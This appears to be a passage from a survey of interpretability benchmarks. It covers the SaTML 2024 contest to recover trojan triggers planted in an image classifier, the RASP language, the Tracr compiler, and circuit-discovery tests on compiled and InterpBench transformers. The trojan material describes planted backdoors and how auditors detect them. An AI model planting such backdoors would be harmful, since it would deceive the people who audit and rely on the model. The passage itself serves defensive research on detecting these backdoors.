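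CLIP's averages ranged from 6 to 21 percent, and people did better with seven of the nine methods. Casper and colleagues concluded that human trials are still the best standard. Their results support a stronger warning against using CLIP to choose among these tools, because it ranked them almost in reverse. It gave its lowest score, 6 percent, to the original feature-level method, which people found the most helpful, and its highest to the Fourier picture of the output neuron, from which people learned nothing.

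Some of its high scores also look accidental. It gave the sandwich 63 percent confidence based on TABOR's images for that trojan, but only 12 percent of people picked the sandwich from the same images. Its confidence in the sandwich was also high with several other methods, so it may have been biased toward that option.

### The 2024 competition

The benchmark then became a contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants had from September 2023 to March 2024 to produce ten images or captions for each of the 12 trojans. The organisers showed each entry to 100 new people and offered $4,000 for the best result above 49 percent. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four of the entries.

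All four faced a problem that Filan had raised in his interview with Casper. Most pictures that a network labels "dog" are pictures of dogs, so a tool that builds an image to get that label should draw a dog, and there is no obvious reason why the image would contain a rare trigger instead.

Tagade and Rumbelow ran into this problem with Prototype Generation, a method that optimises pixels with very few assumptions about how the image should look, so that it doesn't add plausible details the network never learned. When they maximised only the score for a class, the class's ordinary features crowded out the trojan. They then changed the objective and rewarded variety among the images, but the ordinary features still tended to dominate.

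Moore and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, penalised any resemblance to the target class. Their method, FEUD, optimises a rough patch, uses CLIP to describe it in words, and then gives the patch and description to a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which redraws the patch more realistically. The redrawn images were the most realistic in the competition, but each can only be as good as its description. In their paper, *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), the caption for the donut trojan is "there are three donuts in a bag on a table", and the one for the apple is "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands".

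Yun and colleagues refined the retrained-generator method, again penalizing patches that resemble the target class. When choosing among the resulting patches, they also considered which classes the trojaned network had begun to confuse.

Nicolson's entry, TextCAVs, produces words and no images. A single trained layer of weights translates CLIP's embeddings into the activations of the network under study, so any word, such as "fork", can become a direction *v* in those activations. If *g* is the gradient of the score for "cicada" with respect to those activations, the product *g* · *v* measures how quickly the score rises as the activations move towards "fork". A language model supplied a long list of candidate words, and TextCAVs ranked them for each class.

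*Challenges and Prizes*, the results page of MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that ran the contest, ranks Yun and colleagues first with a new record, followed by Moore and colleagues, Nicolson, and Tagade and Rumbelow. Survey participants still could not identify the style trojans, and the competition report by Casper and colleagues leaves open whether the tools fail to capture a style or the participants fail to recognise it.

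The organisers had published all 12 triggers in advance, so entrants could adjust their settings until the images resembled the known answers. UNIST (2024), the South Korean university where Yun and colleagues work, partly credits the win to the team's meticulous adjustment of such settings. This is normal practice in machine learning, but it makes the record weaker evidence of how well the method would do on an undisclosed trigger.

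### Four secret trojans

A second challenge removed that doubt. The network contained four more natural-feature trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. Entrants knew the planted labels and could use any method to make one guess for each trigger.

| Entry | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *True trigger* | *Spoon* | *Carrot* | *Chair* | *Potted plant* |
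| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson (TextCAVs) | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues (FEUD) | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen (SNAFUE) | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Of the 20 guesses, 15 were right, and two of the five entries named all four triggers. This is better evidence than the surveys because the entrants had no list of options to choose from. The result is also impressive because the network had learned some of the rules only weakly. For example, the chair trojan worked on only 17.6 percent of new images that contained a chair, but four of the five entries still found it.

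But these were experts working on the easiest type of trojan. They knew which four labels to investigate and that each trigger was an object found in ordinary photographs. They could also see what kind of object the organisers liked. Earlier triggers included a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut, so a spoon and a carrot were not surprising, and every entrant found the spoon.

Some of the wrong guesses illustrate the problem Filan described. A barrel is shaped like a drum, and boxing gloves belong with a punching bag. SNAFUE had apparently found features that any properly trained classifier might link to those labels, and its images gave no way to tell the normal links from the planted ones.

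The two entries with perfect scores both compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which helped them distinguish triggers from features normally associated with the target class. Nicolson also ran TextCAVs on an ordinary ImageNet classifier and ranked words by how much more the trojaned network responded to them. A word like "glove" should raise the punching-bag score in both networks and so rank low, while "potted plant" should raise it only in the trojaned one. Yun and colleagues looked for differences between the two networks' predictions, such as pairs of classes that only the trojaned network confused.

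A clean network was easy to get here because the benchmark was a standard classifier with some extra training. An auditor examining a company's new model may have no clean version to compare it with. The company might share an earlier version, but comparing the two could reveal only faults introduced later, not those from the original training data. Hubinger's auditing game rules out such comparisons by denying the auditor access to the unaltered model.

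It is hard to say how much the clean network contributed. Moore and colleagues found three of the four triggers without one, as did Tagade and Rumbelow, so the advantage over each entry was a single guess. Nicolson also describes a way to use TextCAVs without a clean network, in which an expert goes through the list of words and removes those that naturally belong with the class. This works well when the planted link is odd, such as a carrot that makes the network classify a picture as a drum, but it would work less well for a fault that looks like a reasonable association.

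## How a RASP program becomes a transformer

The trojan tests could check whether a tool found the trigger, but not whether it correctly described how the network recognised the trigger. Compiled transformers make it possible to check that description. Building one requires a language whose programs a transformer can carry out and a compiler that turns those programs into weights.

### The language

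*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, to give transformers an abstract counterpart, which they had lacked. Recurrent networks, an older kind that reads text one token at a time, already had a well-known one in finite state machines, which move between a fixed set of states as they read.

A RASP program takes a sequence of tokens and returns a sequence of the same length. Its variables are sequence operations, or s-ops, which give one value for each position in the input. The built-in s-op `tokens` returns the input itself, and another, `indices`, returns the position numbers. For the input "hello", `tokens` gives h, e, l, l, o and `indices` gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

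Elementwise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there. Multiplying `indices` by 3 gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, and testing whether `tokens` equals "l" gives no, no, yes, yes, no.

A program moves information between positions with a selector and an aggregation. A selector is a grid of yes-or-no values that determines which positions each position draws on. The programmer defines it with two s-ops, called the keys and the queries, and a condition that compares them. Suppose an input has three tokens, the keys are 0, 1, 2, the queries are 1, 0, 2, and the condition is that the key is smaller than the query.

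| | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position (query 1) | Yes | No | No |
| Second position (query 0) | No | No | No |
| Third position (query 2) | Yes | Yes | No |

The aggregation then averages another s-op over the selected positions. If that s-op has the values 10, 20 and 30, the results are 10, 0 and 15. The second position selected nothing, so it gets a default value of 0.

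Each of these elements corresponds roughly to a part of a transformer.

| RASP | Transformer |
|---|---|
| `tokens` and `indices` | The input embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each token and its position |
| Other s-ops | Information that a layer has added to the residual stream |
| Elementwise operation | An MLP layer |
| Selector | The attention pattern of a head, which determines where it looks |
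| Aggregation | What the head copies from the positions it looks at |

The language also has a transformer's limitations. Only aggregation can move information between positions, just as only attention can in a transformer. A program can't repeat a step as many times as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another can depend only on the values at those two positions.

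Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for tasks such as reversing a sequence, sorting it, counting how often each token occurs, and checking whether parentheses balance. Their software works out how many layers and attention heads a program needs, but does not compute any weights. To test its estimates, they trained four transformers of the estimated size on each of eight tasks. The best of the four exceeded 99.5 percent accuracy on seven tasks and reached 96 percent on the eighth, ranking tokens by frequency. Smaller networks usually did worse. For reversing a sequence, average accuracy fell from 99.9 to 23.1 percent when the network had one layer instead of two.

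Sorting was an exception, because trained networks with only one layer averaged 99.0 percent even though the RASP program needs two. Their attention was spread fairly evenly over the input, which suggests that they counted how often each of the 100 possible symbols occurred and used the counts to place them in order. This method works only because the set of symbols is limited, whereas the RASP program can sort symbols from a set of any size.

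A RASP program therefore shows one way for a transformer to do a task, but a trained transformer may do it another way. Weiss and colleagues steered training towards the program's solution by also penalising differences from its attention patterns. On all three tasks where they tried this, the networks exceeded 99 percent accuracy with attention patterns similar to the intended ones. But similar attention patterns don't show what the MLP layers compute, so the program still isn't ground truth for the network's full mechanism.

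### From program to weights in six steps

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler of the same name that turns a program into a working transformer. The compiler takes a program in a slightly modified version of RASP, a list of allowed tokens and a maximum input length. According to DeepMind's documentation for the software, it computes all the weights directly, without training.

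The main example is a three-line program called `frac_prevs`. At each position, it computes what fraction of the tokens up to and including the current one are "x".

| Line | What it computes |
|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1 where the token is "x", and 0 elsewhere |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | A selector that picks the current position and all earlier ones |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | The average of `is_x` over the selected positions |

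Tracr compiles it as follows.

1. **Draw a graph of the computation.** Every operation becomes a node, with arrows from the nodes it depends on. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, `prevs` depends on `indices`, and `frac_prevs` depends on both `is_x` and `prevs`.

2. **Work out which values each s-op can take.** The list is always finite because the tokens and the input length are limited. `is_x` can be only 0 or 1. If no input is longer than four tokens, `frac_prevs` can take only seven values: 0, ¼, ⅓, ½, ⅔, ¾ and 1. The compiler's list may include some values that never occur, but it won't miss any.

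3. **Translate each node separately into a piece of a transformer.** Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, and each pair of a selector and an aggregation becomes an attention head. Tracr takes these from a library of blocks that Lindner and colleagues designed by hand.

4. **Assign the pieces to layers.** A transformer alternates attention and MLP layers, and each piece must come after the pieces it depends on. Tracr finds the longest chain of operations leading to each node and then tries to combine pieces that can run in parallel. The result is always correct but sometimes has more layers than necessary.

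5. **Lay out the residual stream.** Every s-op gets its own dimensions, meaning its own places in the list of numbers at each token position. No other s-op uses these dimensions in any layer.

6. **Fill in the weight matrices.** Up to this point Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension has a name, such as `tokens:x`. It now converts the Craft model into plain matrices of numbers for a standard transformer.

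The programmer chooses one of two encodings for each s-op. A categorical encoding has one dimension for each possible value and puts a 1 in the dimension for the current value and a 0 in the others. For example, if an s-op can take the values 0, 1, 2 or 3, the value 2 becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). A numerical encoding stores the value itself in a single dimension.

Categorical encodings use more dimensions than numerical ones, but they let an MLP block work as a lookup table with one entry for each possible value. For numerical inputs, the block divides the range into small intervals and assigns an output to each. Selectors in Tracr accept only categorical keys and queries. Averages usually need a numerical encoding, because averaging several categorical codes would give a mixture that doesn't represent any single value.

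### Following one input through the layers

The compiled `frac_prevs` model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, including one for each token, one for each position, and `one`, which always contains 1 and which the layers use as a constant. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, both in numerical encoding.

Lindner and colleagues run the model on the input bos, x, a, c, x. The special token "bos" marks the beginning of the sequence, and position numbers start after it. The next table lists what each part of the model writes.

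| Part of the model | Dimensions it writes to | bos | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Tokens (a 1 in the dimension named) | `tokens:bos` | `tokens:x` | `tokens:a` | `tokens:c` | `tokens:x` |
| Embedding | Positions (a 1 in the dimension named) | None | `indices:0` | `indices:1` | `indices:2` | `indices:3` |
| Embedding | `one` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First attention layer | None | | | | | |
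| First MLP layer | `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second attention layer | `frac_prevs` | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second MLP layer | None | | | | | |

Tracr's transformers always begin with an attention layer, but the program has to compute `is_x` before averaging it, so the first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP layer reads the token dimensions and writes 1 into `is_x` at the two positions that contain "x".

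The second attention layer computes the averages. At the position of "c", it selects x, a and c, whose `is_x` values are 1, 0 and 0, and writes their average, 1/3, into `frac_prevs`. At the last position it selects all four tokens, two of which are "x", and writes 1/2. The second MLP layer does nothing, and the model returns the contents of `frac_prevs`, which are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

The complete mechanism is therefore one MLP layer and one attention head, and the two variables are stored in dimensions with known names. If a circuit-discovery tool includes the first attention layer in its diagram of this model, the experimenters can be certain that the diagram is wrong.

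### How attention is made to follow a selector

A selector gives yes-or-no answers, but an attention head works with continuous weights. The head first computes a score *s* for every position it might look at. It then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. The weight on position *j* is

e^(*s*ⱼ) / Σ e^(*s*ₖ),

where the sum runs over all positions *k*. The output is the average of the values at those positions, weighted in this way.

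Tracr first sets the score to 1 for selected positions and 0 for the others. In an aggregation like the one in `frac_prevs`, it gives the start token a score of 1/2. Softmax over these scores would approximate the selector poorly. At the first "x" in the example, the head should attend only to that token, but the token's attention weight would be e¹ / (e¹ + e^(1/2) + 3e⁰), or about 0.37. Each of the three later tokens would get about 0.14. One of these is the other "x", so the result would be about 0.50 instead of 1.

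To fix this, Tracr multiplies all the scores by 100, which makes them 100 for selected positions, 50 for the start token and 0 for the rest. Softmax depends on the differences between scores, so the start token's weight is e^(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², times that of a selected token. The weight on unselected tokens is even smaller. The selected positions therefore share almost all the attention equally, as the aggregation requires.

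The start token handles positions where the selector picks nothing. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head must attend to something. If every score were 0, it would attend to all positions equally, as though the selector had picked every one. In the earlier example with the values 10, 20 and 30, the second position would then receive their average, 20, instead of the default 0. The start token prevents this because its score of 50 exceeds the zeros, so the head attends only to it and retrieves the default value. When the selector picks any ordinary token, that token's score of 100 exceeds the start token's.

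Learned models may use a similar trick. Weiss and colleagues cite an earlier finding that many attention heads in BERT sometimes focus on the tokens that separate pieces of text, possibly as a way of doing nothing. They suggest that such tokens could also help a transformer count.

Tracr uses the start token to count how many positions a selector picks, a quantity called the selector width. Averaging alone can't do this, because an average doesn't depend on how many equal values went into it. For this purpose, Tracr raises the start token's score to that of a selected token, so the head always looks at it. It also sets the value to 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. If the selector picks *w* tokens, the head divides its attention equally among *w* + 1 positions, only one of which has the value 1, and its output is

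*x* = 1/(1 + *w*).

The next MLP layer recovers the count by computing *w* = 1/*x* − 1.

Lindner and colleagues' second main example, `sort_unique`, depends on this operation to sort a list of distinct numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's position in the sorted list. For the input 3, 1, 2, the model computes the following values.

| Number | Smaller numbers (*w*) | Attention output, 1/(1 + *w*) | Target position after the MLP layer |
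|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

A second attention layer then moves the numbers. Each position copies the number whose target position matches its own, so the output is 1, 2, 3. This layer uses target positions as keys, so Tracr has to store them in a categorical encoding.

### What the compiler cannot translate

`sort_unique` can't handle duplicates, because two equal numbers would have the same target position. The original RASP sorting program breaks ties with a combined selector, which picks a token if it is smaller than the current one, or equal to it and earlier in the list. Tracr supports such combinations only in simple cases.

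The difficulty comes from how attention heads compute scores. Adding the scores of two selectors gives 2 where both apply, 1 where only one does, and 0 elsewhere. This works for "and" if the start token gets a score of 1.5, because then only positions where both selectors apply score higher. It doesn't work for "or", which should treat positions with scores of 1 and 2 alike. After the scores are multiplied by 100, positions with a score of 2 leave almost no attention for those with a score of 1. Lindner and colleagues prove that a single head can't implement "or" for two selectors that use separate variables, except in very restricted cases.

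A programmer can avoid the problem by combining variables first. If two variables have ten possible values each, every pair of values can be represented by one new variable that an ordinary selector can use. But this variable needs 100 dimensions, and the extra MLP block that computes it breaks the simple correspondence between selectors and heads. Sorting has a simpler solution, which is to add a small amount to each number according to its position so that no two are equal. With such changes, Lindner and colleagues could compile programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper.

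Other compilers have different limits. *ALTA* describes a RASP-inspired language that can express loops and a compiler that can produce Universal Transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, compile lists of condition-and-action rules into networks that can fill in a template after seeing one example of it. The mechanism of these networks is known down to the individual connection, but they have no MLP layers and differ from standard transformers in other ways.

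Smolensky and colleagues also describe work by Friedman and colleagues (2023), who train a transformer and then convert it into a readable program. To make this possible, they restrict the transformer so that every variable has its own dimensions and each head attends to exactly one position at a time. The mechanism is learned in training and can be read from the program, but only because the restrictions rule out most of what an ordinary transformer could learn.

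### How compiled weights differ from learned ones

A transformer could in principle learn the weights that Tracr produces, but they look very different from those of a trained language model. For comparison, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design of such models.

| | Transformer compiled by Tracr | Trained language model |
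|---|---|---|
| Position of features | Each lies along its own axis of the residual stream | Usually a direction that involves many dimensions |
| Use of dimensions | Each variable keeps its own in every layer | Features probably share dimensions |
| Origin of the layers | Hand-designed blocks | Training |
| Layer normalisation | None | Usually before each attention and MLP layer |
| Attention | Positions are selected or not, with equal weight on those selected | Any weights that add up to 1 |
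| Output | One definite value per position | A probability for every possible next token |

The alignment with the axes makes compiled models unusually easy to read. Anyone can print the residual stream of the `frac_prevs` model and see a column containing 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, without any interpretability tool. Lindner and colleagues note that a simple change would hide this column. The residual stream could be rotated, which mixes all 14 dimensions together, and the layers adjusted to undo the rotation when they read from it. The model would compute exactly the same thing, but no single dimension would hold `frac_prevs`.

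Reserving separate dimensions for every variable is also wasteful. Only "x" matters here, so the model never distinguishes "b" from "a" or "c", yet "b" has its own dimension from the first layer to the last. Trained networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This makes networks harder to interpret, because a tool that reads one feature also picks up traces of others.

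Layer normalisation rescales the numbers at each token position to a standard spread before they enter a layer, which keeps training stable. It would interfere with Tracr's numerical encodings. A value of 1/3 in the `frac_prevs` dimension would become larger or smaller depending on the values in the other dimensions, so the next layer would not receive a consistent value.

The limits on attention and output come from RASP itself. A trained head can put 70 percent of its weight on one word and spread the rest over five others, but a selector cannot represent such uneven weights. Circuits in language models often consist of parts that each make certain next words somewhat more or less likely. A compiled model has no such parts because RASP programs compute a single answer.

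Most language models use causal attention, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. RASP normally lets every position attend in both directions, as do the models in Lindner and colleagues' main examples. Tracr can also compile for causal attention, but some programs then need rewriting. `frac_prevs` becomes simpler, because causal attention already excludes later tokens. The standard program for computing the length of the input stops working, because early positions can't attend to the tokens that follow. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* (2023) uses a restricted, causal version of RASP, called RASP-L, to study ordinary generative transformers.

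Lindner and colleagues think that better compilers could remove many of these differences. They suggest, for example, training each layer separately to do its assigned task and then assembling the trained layers by hand. But they expect compiled models to remain simpler than learned ones, and they doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model. A tool might also succeed on a compiled model only by exploiting its tidy layout, which would make a good result less informative.

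### Compressing a compiled model

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by forcing their variables to share dimensions. They kept the layers exactly as Tracr built them but placed a matrix *W* between the layers and the residual stream. Each layer still reads and writes lists of *D* numbers. *W* converts what a layer writes into a shorter list of *d* numbers, and its transpose converts the short list back into *D* numbers when a layer reads it.

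They trained only *W* and used the same *W* throughout the model. The training gave equal weight to two penalties, one for any difference between the final outputs of the two models and one for the squared difference between their outputs at each layer. The second penalty was meant to make the compressed model follow the original's steps as well as reach the same answers.

The researchers reduced the residual stream for `frac_prevs` from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance, but errors grew below 6. They then examined how an 8-dimensional version stored the original 14 features, which they could do only because they knew what each feature was.

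The features that matter most for the task, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly had their own dimensions. The model had discarded the dimensions for "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't require. It stored the position numbers in overlapping directions. This overlap agrees with earlier research on superposition in very small networks, which found that features are more likely to overlap if they rarely occur together. Position numbers never occur together, because each token has only one. `is_x` and `tokens:x` also overlapped somewhat, probably because they carry nearly the same information.

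For comparison, Lindner and colleagues compressed the same model with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. This method did not single out the features needed for the task. A feature can vary a great deal without affecting the answer, as the identity of the tokens other than "x" does here.

The results for `sort_unique` were less reassuring. The compressed model sorted with nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs did not match the original's. Lindner and colleagues measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity stayed at about 0.8.

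They traced the discrepancy to the target positions. The original model encodes these categorically, with a separate dimension for each possible position. The compressed model appeared to use only one dimension, which suggests it had switched to a numerical encoding, in which a larger number means a later position. It did so even though the layers were frozen and training penalised any departure from the original layer outputs.

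Compression leaves the model without an exact ground truth. Suppose a tool reports that the first MLP layer of the compressed model writes a single number that grows with the target position. If Lindner and colleagues are right about the new encoding, the report is correct, but an examiner who relied on the compiler's labels would mark it wrong. The same examiner would give full marks to a report that described a separate dimension for each position, even though that describes the model before compression.

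The compressed model sorts numbers almost perfectly, so the examiner still has behavioural ground truth, meaning knowledge of what the model does. Some of the mechanistic ground truth may survive too. If the model still counts smaller numbers in its first attention layer and moves the numbers in its second, a test of only which layer performs each step would remain valid. But neither the accuracy figure nor a cosine similarity of 0.8 can confirm that the layers still work this way. Someone would have to work out how the compressed model operates, which compiled models were supposed to make unnecessary.

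Lindner and colleagues call the result a setback for adding compression to the compiler, but they also see an opportunity to learn which encodings a network prefers. Researchers can compare a compressed model with its program where the two differ, without having to reverse-engineer the whole network. The experiment leaves researchers who test tools with a choice between uncompressed models, which have exact labels but unrealistic weights, and trained ones, whose labels need separate verification. The first tests of circuit-discovery tools on Tracr models used exact labels. InterpBench, a later benchmark, uses models trained to have more realistic weights, under stricter constraints on what each component does.

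## Circuit-discovery tools tested on compiled and semi-synthetic transformers

A circuit-discovery tool treats a transformer as a graph and tries to find the edges that a task requires. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge connects each node to any later node that can read its output from the residual stream. In a compiled transformer, the source program determines the required edges, so researchers can check whether each edge the tool selects is correct.

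### Scoring a circuit

Most tools have a setting that controls how many edges they keep, and a test at a single setting could favour one tool by accident. Researchers therefore try many settings and, at each one, measure the share of true edges the tool keeps (the hit rate) and the share of all other edges it keeps (the false-alarm rate). Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is 1 if the tool ranks every true edge above all the others, and about 0.5 if it ranks edges at random.

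The compiled model `frac_prevs` computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its first attention layer and second MLP layer do nothing, so the edges that leave them are not part of the circuit. Suppose a tool gives five of the model's edges these scores.

| Edge | In the true circuit? | Tool's score |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to first MLP layer | Yes | 0.9 |
| Second attention layer to output | Yes | 0.8 |
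| First attention layer to first MLP layer | No | 0.5 |
| First MLP layer to second attention layer | Yes | 0.4 |
| Second MLP layer to output | No | 0.1 |

If the tool keeps every edge that scores above 0.6, its hit rate is 2/3 and its false-alarm rate is 0. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 lets in one of the two false edges, so the false-alarm rate rises to 1/2 while the hit rate stays the same. At 0.3 the tool also keeps the last true edge, and the hit rate reaches 1. The area under the curve is

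½ × ⅔ + ½ × 1 = ⅚, or about 0.83.

This is also the chance that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The tool ranks one of the six such pairs here in the wrong order.

The area under the ROC curve can overstate a tool's accuracy when the model is large. GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 32,000 edges at this level of detail. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent barely lowers the area but adds more than 300 wrong edges, which is more than some whole circuits contain. Compiled models have so few edges that this problem hardly matters.

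### ACDC on two compiled models

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) reported the first test of this kind in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their own tool, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates a procedure that researchers had been doing by hand.

1. Run the model on a second, "corrupted" input and store the value that every edge carries.
2. Start at the output and take its incoming edges one at a time. Replace the value on each edge with the stored one.
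3. If the output barely changes, delete the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Move back to the earlier nodes and repeat.

"Barely" depends on a threshold *τ*. If *D*(*H*) is the distance between the full model's output and the output of the reduced graph *H*, ACDC deletes an edge when

*D*(*H* without the edge) − *D*(*H*) < *τ*.

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods that they adapted to the task. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over the nodes by gradient descent, with a penalty that favours small circuits. HISP (head importance score for pruning) ranks the nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their importance.

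The tests used two compiled models: `frac_prevs`, whose circuit has 10 edges, and a three-layer list-reversing model, whose circuit has 15. They used two kinds of ablation, replacing values either with those from another input or with zeros. The table gives the areas under the ROC curve.

| Tool | `frac_prevs`, other input | Reversal, other input | `frac_prevs`, zeros | Reversal, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
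| ACDC | 0.68 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| HISP | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

Conmy and colleagues prefer to replace activations with values from another input rather than zeros, because zeros may put a model into a state it never normally enters. None of the tools did well with that method. According to the paper's main text, ACDC had the largest area under the curve on the reversal task, but HISP is far ahead in the detailed figures.

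An area of 0.20 looks worse than guessing partly because the researchers joined the points on each curve with steps that assume the worst about the settings in between. For example, a tool whose only intermediate result keeps half of the true edges and a fifth of the false ones does better than chance, but this rule gives it an area of 0.4.

Swapping in values from another input can also miss parts of a circuit, because a swap has an effect only if the edge carries different values on the two inputs. Position numbers are the same for every input, so Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position information in the corrupted inputs. Otherwise, ACDC missed every component that depends on position alone.

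When ACDC replaced component outputs with zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. This is probably because idle components in a Tracr model already output zeros, so the replacement changes nothing. Trained networks have no such neutral value. On a circuit found by hand in GPT-2 Small, using zeros instead of outputs from other inputs reduced ACDC's area under the curve from 0.87 to 0.54. The perfect score therefore seems to depend on the tidy layout of compiled models, which had been a concern from the start.

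### Recovering the whole program

Two compiled models are very few for a test. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 models, with RASP programs written by language models. The language models' success fell quickly as the programs became harder. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because it is small and the models' weights look very different from trained ones.

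Researchers can also generate compiled models automatically in bulk if the programs don't need to do anything in particular. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each one. They then trained another transformer to reconstruct a program from the weights of its compiled model.

Working alone, the decompiler exactly reproduced 26 percent of 1,000 new programs, and 73 percent of the time it wrote a program with the same input–output behaviour as the original. The abstract's figure of over 30 percent comes from an easier test, in which the decompiler received the correct program up to each point and had to supply only the next piece.

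The 73 percent figure measures only behaviour, and it may be easier to achieve than it sounds. Thurnherr and Riesen examined 10,000 of their random programs and found that about 60 percent behaved identically to at least one other program on every test input. The decompiler is also about a thousand times larger than the models it decompiles, and it was trained only on Tracr's sparse weights, so it offers no direct way to decompile a trained network.

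Friedman and colleagues' readable transformers avoid the last problem because their weights are learned. But their variables are as neatly separated as those in Tracr's models, and this separation would still help a tool tested on them.

### Training a transformer to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, looked for models with both known circuits and realistic weights. Circuits previously found in language models were not reliable enough to test tools against. The best-known one, in GPT-2 Small, handles indirect object identification, such as completing "Ann and Bob were cooking, and Ann handed a knife to" with "Bob". When Gupta and colleagues swapped the outputs of single components, some components outside this circuit affected the answer more than some inside it. Swapping the output of the first MLP layer, which the circuit's discoverers had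 not studied, changed the answer almost every time.

InterpBench consists of 86 small transformers, each trained by gradient descent to follow a circuit chosen in advance. Gupta and colleagues call them semi-synthetic. One follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit, and the other 85 follow the circuits of Tracr models, whose programs came from GPT-4 (26) and TracrBench (59). The tasks include removing repeated tokens and detecting spam by its keywords. Each new transformer has up to four attention heads per layer, whereas a Tracr model usually has one or two. Gupta and colleagues assign each Tracr head to a random head in the same layer of the new transformer, so some heads are not part of the circuit.

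The training builds on interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. An interchange intervention runs a model on one input while setting chosen components to the values they take on another. For example, the compiled `frac_prevs` model can run on x, a, c, x while its first MLP layer takes its values from a run on a, x, a, a. The model then returns 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, the correct answer for the second input, because all its information about the tokens passes through that layer. The new transformer must return the same numbers after the same swap in its own first MLP layer. Training penalises any difference in output, for every component that has a counterpart in the compiled model.

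This leaves a loophole, because the training never swaps components that have no counterpart. Gupta and colleagues illustrate it with a network that should compute 3*x* + 2 using only one of its three components. The network could instead divide the work as follows and add up the results.

| Component | Computes | Value at *x* = 1 | Value at *x* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the intended circuit) | 3*x* | 3 | 15 |
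| B (outside the circuit) | *x* | 1 | 5 |
| C (outside the circuit) | 2 − *x* | 1 | −3 |
| Sum | 3*x* + 2 | 5 | 17 |

If the network runs on *x* = 1 but A takes its value from *x* = 5, the sum is 15 + 1 + 1 = 17, as the intended circuit requires. The network passes, although B and C both respond to the input and cancel out. If B takes its value from *x* = 5 instead, the sum is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, when it should have stayed at 5.

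Gupta and colleagues close the loophole with a "strictness loss". During training they also swap components outside the circuit, one at a time, and penalise any departure from the correct answer. A third penalty applies to wrong answers when nobody intervenes. They trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until all three kinds of check succeeded every time on held-out inputs.

In a new test of those 16, swapping a component outside the circuit changed at most 9 percent of the outputs, and usually none. Models trained without the strictness loss often had components outside the circuit that strongly affected the outputs.

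The strictness loss still allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant, since swapping a constant for the same value has no effect. It also allows components to compensate for each other, so that the output stays correct when training disables only one of them. To discourage such compensation, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of the outside components at once for the 69 models they added later.

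### How realistic the trained models are

For comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained "natural" transformers on the same tasks with no intended circuit. They first compared the models' weight distributions using KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. For `frac_prevs`, the divergence from the natural model was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the InterpBench model. This is fairly weak evidence of realism, because randomly shuffling the weights in a matrix would leave their distribution unchanged.

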